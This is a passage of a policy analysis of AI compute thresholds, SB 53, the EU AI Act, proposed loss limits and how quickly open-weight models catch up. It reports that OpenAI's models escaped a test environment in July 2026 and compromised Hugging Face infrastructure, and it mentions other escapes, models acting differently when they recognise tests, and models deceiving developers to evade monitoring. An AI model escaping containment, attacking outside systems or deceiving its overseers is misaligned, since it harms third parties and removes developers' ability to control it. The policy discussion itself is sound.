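Growing training budgets also push more models past a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have joined GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that any rule based on training compute will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise its threshold over time. Epoch probably undercounts these models, because it tracks notable and well-documented ones, and models near a threshold are less likely to be either once the frontier has moved far beyond it. But Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025,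 and if developers have since learned to do more with smaller training runs, fewer models may cross the threshold than they expected.

Some of these models may be dangerous. Because methods improve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 should be far more capable than GPT-4 was. If a capability is dangerous regardless of what defenders have, as step-by-step help in making a pathogen might be, then more of the models above the threshold will have it every year, and most of the models overwhelming a regulator will be ones that do need review. Other capabilities become less dangerous as defenders catch up. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat while only attackers have it, but much less of one once every software company has used a better model to check its own code. Reviewing two hundred models of that kind by then would waste the regulator's time.

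So people who want thresholds to rise and people who want them to fall may both be right, about different dangers. Both errors can also happen at once. In 2028, a regulator could receive many reports on ordinary office assistants while someone trains a dangerous model with slightly less compute than the threshold.

### What counts as training compute

These calculations treat training compute as a single, easily measured number. That was roughly true when training meant one long run of predicting text, but it is less true now.

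The biggest complication is reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

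oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects the figures behind this reply. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores 137, well below o3, which scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anyone watching only the first phase of training would have missed most of these differences in capability. According to oaoage, Anthropic also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

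California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company can therefore cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold through a series of updates. If it trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then makes three successive updates of 2 × 10^25 each, the third takes the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Counting updates closes a loophole in the law, but a forecast of when the threshold goes stale can still be wrong. A rate of progress measured on pretraining alone will be too low for a capability that comes mainly from reinforcement learning that uses little compute.

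Whether a model trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, crosses a compute threshold can depend on whether the compute used to write that text counts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each word fragment, and generating text takes about two. By that rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. If a teacher model with a trillion weights wrote all the text, the writing took another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total of 2.6 × 10^25 is over the threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, while California's definition does not mention it.

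Even a clear rule would be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer sees only a bill for the text, not how much compute was used to generate it. On a natural reading of either law, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. If it did, almost every model that had learned from a frontier model's answers would count as a frontier model. The teacher will usually have passed the threshold, so the regulator knows about it but has no reason to know about the student.

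Neither threshold counts the compute used when someone runs a model. A user can let a reasoning model write for longer, or run many copies and keep the best result. R therefore varies with how much compute a person seeking a dangerous answer is willing to use, and that amount can grow after the developer has finished training and made its calculations. If the switch to reasoning models really was worth a tenfold gain, it would have more than used up a fivefold margin.

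### Claude models under the California line

On December 4, 2026, in the same reply to OpenAI, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The thread also cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low because later phases of training were left out.

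A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model under SB 53, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic is still covered as a company if any of its models exceeded that threshold, which seems likely judging by the word "most", but it must report incidents only for those models. SB 53 encourages reports about the others without requiring them. This is an awkward result after fourteen months, since the legislators' stated aim was to track the frontier.

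Between the signing of SB 53 and the disclosure, 1.2 years passed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start would have reached the threshold in that time. At tenfold a year, so would one that needed about 1.5 × 10^27. At any plausible rate, then, the formula predicts that the leading capabilities of autumn 2025 would be available below the threshold by now. The prediction held, but this was an easy test. It can't show which rate is right, because nobody knows how much compute today's Claude models would have taken with the methods of 2025.

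A more important problem is that the formula assumes a capability first appears above the compute threshold and then needs less compute over time. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below the threshold from the start. For their new capabilities, R was already smaller than C, so the threshold's working life was negative.

A commenter in the same thread says the disclosure could mean either that training a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders thought (a mistake about R) or that methods are improving more easily than they thought (a mistake about g). There is some evidence for the first. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. One such estimate came from another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, using about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and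 8-bit arithmetic. The revised guess is 25,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the chips halves the total, and 16-bit arithmetic roughly halves it again because each chip performs fewer operations per second, so the new estimate is about 0.75 × 10^26.

These are one outsider's guesses. If an analyst believes the margin is five but R is really four times smaller, the true margin is 1.25, and at tenfold progress a year the threshold lasts about five weeks. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without setting their size, so two developers who use the same chips for the same number of weeks could fall on opposite sides of the threshold if their number formats differ.

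backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov is less alarmed and replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Commenters in the thread guess that Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models took more than 10^26 operations to train. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, someone copying it would still need 10^26. Clusters of that scale are hard to hide, so Nesov's reply is fair as far as monitoring goes. It is not very reassuring about California's threshold, because the copy would fall almost exactly on it.

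### The Hugging Face break-in

The second test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. People who argued for reporting rules had something close to this in mind. But California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

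"Threshold" here is easily mistaken for the compute line. The text of SB 53 points to a different one. A developer has to report a critical safety incident, and the Act recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
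- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside any evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The break-in is not known to have hurt anyone or done damage close to that scale, which rules out the first three kinds.

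The fourth is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and whether it applies is debatable. OpenAI was testing for hacking, and a test designed to elicit hacking is arguably not one designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. Even then, someone would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The state evidently didn't think the fourth applied.

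The Act's definition of harm was enough by itself to exclude the break-in from the reporting duty, regardless of how much compute went into OpenAI's models. Even a compute threshold of zero would not have changed that. The threshold is a separate condition, because the duty covers only frontier models, and it would have mattered if the Act had defined harm more broadly.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 also support this reading, because they drop the compute test for the model and refer to any foundation model of a frontier developer. Loss of control still has to cause death or bodily injury to count as a critical safety incident. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a cost test, but its definition of a safety incident included events that raised the risk of critical harm without causing any. Scott Wiener,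 who wrote both bills, now says the governor should have gone with SB 1047.

Before the bill reached the governor, its sponsors excluded models below the compute threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this among the changes they made to satisfy opponents. Restoring those models would have helped with the Claude models that Kaplan described, but it would have done nothing about Hugging Face unless legislators had also widened the definition of harm.

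Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under European law, and OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office. The European compute threshold is ten times lower, but if OpenAI's models had passed 10^26, they were above both thresholds and compute can't explain the difference in reporting duties. Whether or not they had, the harm tests differ, because the EU Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and has no billion-dollar minimum. However, Herbosch warns that similar incidents in future may not be reportable under European law.

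OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state published a review on November 18. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The review recommends wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. None of the headline recommendations concerns the 10^26 threshold, which fits the view that the threshold was not what kept the break-in unreported. Standards for all companies would cover developers whose models stay below the threshold, and sixteen days later Kaplan's disclosure showed that some of the world's leading models were below it.

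## Lowering, indexing or replacing a compute threshold

Once a threshold is outdated, legislators can lower it, make it fall on a schedule, or tie the legal duties to something other than compute. Lowering it is the simplest option, and a leading AI developer asked for this in 2026.

### A lower line

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating frontier AI, written mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic proposes a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The rules would cover only developers that exceed this threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator.

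Cutting the threshold C by a factor of ten multiplies the margin R/C by ten, however much compute the dangerous capability requires. By the staleness formula, this adds ln(10)/ln(g) years to the threshold's working life, where g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. That is 2.1 years if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold, 1.0 at tenfold and 0.8 at sixteenfold.

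Lowering a threshold gains less time if models with the capability in question can already be trained with less compute than the old threshold. Suppose such a model needs 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP, an outsider's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. California's threshold of 10^26 already misses it. A threshold of 10^25 would cover it with a 7.5-fold margin, which would last 1.8 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year and less than nine months if it falls sixteenfold a year.

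David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold as low as 10^25 FLOP would hurt small companies. In October, he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill Anthropic was showing to members of Congress could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30 he argued that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, so the rules would reach small firms and independent developers, and richer rivals could absorb the cost more easily.

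The size condition addresses most of this. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have no obligations under the June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson described the draft bill as representing the framework's proposals. If Congress passed a version without the size condition, Sacks would have a much better case. 10^27 also looks too high for some leading models, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

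The law could still eventually cover more companies. Anthropic's proposal would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation, but the AI market may grow much faster than prices do. If it does, more companies will pass $500 million, and by then almost any general-purpose model may pass 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold would then exclude no one, and the law would in practice regulate large AI companies. Those would still be far from most of the companies in Silicon Valley, and a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford an evaluator.

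A more serious problem with the size condition is that it exempts a small developer however dangerous its model is. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million, about a seventieth of the research spending that would bring a developer under the rules. The tenfold cut therefore does not delay the point at which small developers can train a dangerous model outside the rules.

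Anthropic expects its own compute threshold to become outdated. The framework allows for a switch to a capability-based threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, and Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The draft bill may be less flexible. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) complains that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules. A compute threshold that only Congress could change would be similarly inflexible.

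### A line that moves

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act already tells the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model then needs less compute. Cheaper hardware, however, lets more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator can't keep up.

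The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the whole law. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the act, and then the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If drafting and consultation take six months and neither extends the period, the process takes nine months.

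California is slower. Its Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and ordinary state laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass. If the department had recommended a lower threshold in mid-November 2026 and legislators had passed it in 2027, it would have begun to apply on January 1, 2028, about thirteen and a half months after the recommendation. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling during these delays:

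| Algorithmic progress a year | Time a tenfold cut buys | Fall in required compute over 9 months | Fall over 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.8-fold | 7.5-fold |
| Tenfold | 1.0 year | 5.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 years | 8-fold | 23-fold |

If progress is tenfold a year, it would cancel out a tenfold cut in California's threshold before the cut applied to anyone. Drafters should therefore choose a threshold suited to the day the amendment takes effect. They can calculate it by dividing today's preferred threshold by g^L, where g is the yearly factor of progress and L is the delay in years.

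The Commission can act more quickly on a single worrying model by designating it as a systemic risk, even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. Somebody must first notice the model, though, which is easier when it is on public sale than when a company uses it only internally.

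Indexing the threshold would avoid the delay. The law would set a starting threshold C₀ and a yearly factor g, and the threshold after t years would be C₀/g^t, much as governments index tax brackets to inflation. A regulator can get the same result by keeping the threshold fixed and adjusting each model's compute for the efficiency of its methods. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would count as much as a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

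Developers would count their own operations, as they do now. A public body, such as the EU's AI Office, would have to estimate g, probably by finding the models that reach each capability level with the least compute. Many of those models are below the threshold, so their developers don't have to report anything. A government could fix this by setting a second, much lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, above which developers would have to report only their training compute.

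Errors in g compound. If the index assumes threefold progress a year and actual progress is tenfold, after two years the threshold has fallen ninefold while the compute requirement has fallen a hundredfold, leaving the threshold about eleven times too high. If the index assumes tenfold and actual progress is threefold, the threshold ends up about eleven times too low, and the regulator has to deal with many harmless models. Correcting the index every year would limit the error from one wrong estimate to about 3.3-fold.

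An indexed threshold also needs a floor. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^21 after five years, and university groups would have to file safety reports. Most of those reports would cover models that can't do much, because efficiency has improved far less for small training runs than for large ones.

### Whether compute is worth using at all

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives practical reasons for using compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Training costs also rise with compute, so the rules mostly fall on companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler would not use compute to decide which safeguards a model needs.

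Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones, and better data or more computing during use can improve a model without increasing its training compute. If governments insist on using compute, Hooker recommends setting the threshold relative to other recent models and combining it with other measures of risk. A relative threshold, such as the top 5% of each year's models by compute, would keep the regulator's workload steady. But if half of the year's models were dangerous, it would miss most of them.

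Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written about a year after GPT-4 came out, compares the thresholds with American bank rules that depend on a bank's size. Companies generally want to grow, so they have some reason to accept rules that apply to large ones. But developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

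That is true, but under today's laws the extra incentive is probably small. California's transparency reports and its fines of up to $1 million are minor compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions. A licence that took a year to get would create a much stronger incentive. Ball's main example is also weaker than it seems. Cohere released a model that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many weights, but training compute also depends on the amount of text, so the reduction in compute may have been much smaller.

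Ball also argues that a compute threshold causes problems whether the government raises it or leaves it unchanged. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the rules cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies reach the same capabilities without oversight. If it stays the same, much of the AI industry eventually comes under supervision. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, though reporting at the frontier could continue. He would rely instead on existing law, technical standards and good testing practices.

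A low compute threshold that applies only to large developers avoids the second half of the dilemma but not the first, because small developers go unwatched. Ball's confidence that large companies can be left to test their own models now looks misplaced, given what some of those models did during tests in 2026.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a way to protect small developers, which is almost the reverse of Sacks's complaint. Testing a model properly for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive. Without a cheap filter, a government that wanted to catch dangerous models would have to order these tests for every new model, and many startups couldn't pay for them. Other filters, such as the number of users, can often be applied only after release. Transformer therefore recommends testing every model above the threshold and restricting only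 those found to be dangerous.

The defence also rests on a claim that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, which is no longer true, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Reasoning models had already weakened the claim. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws around the world were based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Transformer proposes counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or adding a clause, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge", to cover any model as capable as those above the threshold.

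Heim, Koessler and Transformer all accept that compute can't show whether a model is dangerous. They disagree with critics about whether an easily applied filter that misses some dangerous models is better than the available alternatives. In 2024, the models it missed were mostly behind the frontier. By late 2026, some were at the frontier, which makes compute hard to defend as the only filter.

### Company size and capability tests

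A trigger based on a company's size doesn't weaken when algorithms improve. It is hard to avoid except by staying small, and it can cover every model the company trains, including those it never sells. Spending is a better measure of size than revenue because a developer spends money before it has a product to sell.

A trigger based on company size doesn't cover small firms or anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. It is therefore much better at dealing with accidents inside leading laboratories than at stopping misuse by outsiders. As training gets cheaper, more of the danger comes from people it doesn't cover.

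Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. If a law covers any model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it applies whether training took 10^27 FLOP or 10^23. The main difficulty is that nobody can test a capability until a model has it, and by then someone can steal the weights or use them inside the company. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects them to get better at recognising tests.

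Transformer's concern about cost is easier to address. A regulator could start with ordinary benchmarks, which most developers run anyway, and require the expensive tests only for models that score above a set level. For example, that level might be 2.65, GPT-5's score on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. A developer could still train a model to do badly on the benchmarks, and a specialised biology model might score close to zero on them and yet be very dangerous. So a capability trigger would need auditors and a separate rule for specialised models.

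### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist, proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a rescaled form of loss. For a text of N tokens (the word fragments that models read) that the model hasn't seen, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

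Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The common limits would be a temporary stopping point, unlike the thresholds in California and the EU, which mainly trigger paperwork.

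A loss limit is attractive because, unlike a compute threshold, it doesn't become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If a new method trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the loss is the same, so the developer reaches the limit just as it would have with the old method.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a limit could start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, and about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration may partly reflect larger training runs, so it isn't a direct measure of algorithmic progress.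 The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures in December and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, such as the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7. A loss limit would also have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

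Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on pretraining loss set in 2023, a little below GPT-4's level, would probably have allowed most of that progress.

The second drawback is that developers can manipulate the number. oaoage reports that a company can get a worse loss from an equally capable model by changing how it trains the model or formats the test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but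 would probably miss some subtler ones.

Kaplan's third worry is that companies would respond to a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives as evidence that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that there are signs flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could make models less safe while appearing to hold them back.

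Loss is also hard to compare between companies, though this problem is easier to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the other splits it into 320, its loss is about 0.63 per token, so it crosses a limit of 0.7 without predicting any better. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both. The companies would also have to use the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

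Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about what companies would do while they waited. Researchers could keep inventing better training methods without using them in a large run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes this danger from Anthropic's reply. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic progress as well, which is much harder to monitor than a training run. They still support a loss limit on its own, provided an independent party judges compliance, because a delay has value even if companies later make up some of the lost progress.

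Kaplan would keep loss as one of four measures, along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems a better basis for a limit than loss alone, since a company would find it hard to hide progress on all four at once. But companies would also have more to argue about when the measures conflict.

### Changing the duties

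A better trigger wouldn't have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California, because the state's definition of harm excluded it. Anthropic's framework would probably have excluded it too. The framework would require developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt, but a loss of control would still be reportable only if it caused death or injury.

OpenAI's request in August dealt with the definition. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI describes these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The break-in fits that description closely, but a model sabotaging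 its own developer's research would not. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

Because the request concerns frontier models, these duties would still apply only to models above the 10^26 threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt. The baseline standards that California recommended in November for all AI companies could cover those models. They could also cover the small firms Sacks worries about, so whether his objection applies to them would depend on how demanding the standards are.

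OpenAI's emphasis on training and evaluation also makes sense given how long companies keep their best models unreleased. Anthropic's loss curve ends with three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic had not released any of them by early December, when the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic had released.

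## Measuring how soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting access to a closed model keeps a capability from outsiders only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, so it is the longest such a restriction can stay effective.

If open-weight models lag by six months and a developer starts screening customers two months after release, the screening can limit access to a capability for at most four months. The six months start again with each new closed model. A developer that always restricts its latest model keeps giving defenders a head start, but it can't keep any one capability restricted for long.

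Defenders can find many vulnerabilities if they get a head start with a capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that similarly capable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, so by Anthropic's account the head start lasted about four months.

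### From two dates to a lag

The basic method is simple:

1. Choose a capability and a test that measures it.
2. Pick a score on that test.
3. Find the first closed model to reach the score and the first open-weight model to match it.
4. Subtract the closed model's date from the open-weight model's date.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, which matched it on several tests, on January 20, 2025. The lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

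The measured lag also depends on which date is used for each model. According to Epoch AI's table of models, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, 117 days later. That gap is about as long as most estimates of the whole lag. For an open-weight model, the right date is the day the weights come out. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service twelve days before it published the weights.

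The choice of test and the definition of a match can matter even more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI, which ignores differences small enough to be chance, rated it level with the best closed model of the day, so the lag was zero. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, requires an equal or higher score and gets a lag of 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis used other tests and concluded that open-weight models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, a lag of more than seven months.

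All of these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. Someone setting an access limit needs to know when open-weight models will match today's closed ones, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

### Months and points

Analysts also report the gap in points, meaning the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a given day. For the same time lag, this gap is larger when closed models improve faster. If the best closed score rises 2 points a month and open-weight models follow the same path four months later, the gap is 8 points. If closed models speed up to 4 points a month and open-weight models stay four months behind, the gap eventually grows to 16 points.

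A big closed release similarly widens the gap in points in a single day without changing the lag, because the best open-weight model still matches the same older closed model. The lag then grows by one day each day until someone publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, by Raschka's count, and 93 days behind on December 3. By then it scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

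A gap in months measures how long defenders have to prepare, while a gap in points measures how much weaker an attacker's tools are in the meantime. If progress is steady, one can be converted into the other. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this with data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

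Points from different editions of an index are hard to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. After Epoch recalculated the index with more data, the gap was under 3 points.

### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers models released since January 2023. It averages how long open models lagged behind closed ones across all the scores that both had reached. The headline figure is three months, though the calculation gives 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Individual lags vary widely. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

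Epoch AI used a different method for its next estimate, which covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading closed models and found the most recent date when the closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. This method favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months.

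The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, the new figure is well inside the old confidence interval, and the choice of rule shifts the estimate by more than the increase between editions.

Raschka uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and measures the lag on the day each model's weights became public:

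| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The table covers selected major releases and shows no clear trend. Trends in the lag have also been a poor basis for forecasts. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of the shrinking gap to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka published the 93-day figure on that date. Mozilla's data would support a similar forecast. The task length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and if both of Mozilla's trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months.

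Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a much longer lag, saying open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. This is an experienced observer's judgement, which may reflect weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

### Public and private tests

Benchmarks can miss such weaknesses when models have been trained on leaked questions or tuned to the test, especially if the test is public. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks tested for this effect by comparing nine public tests with eight private ones. It set thresholds on most tests at intervals of five percentage points and measured the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one, which gave about 110 lags. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

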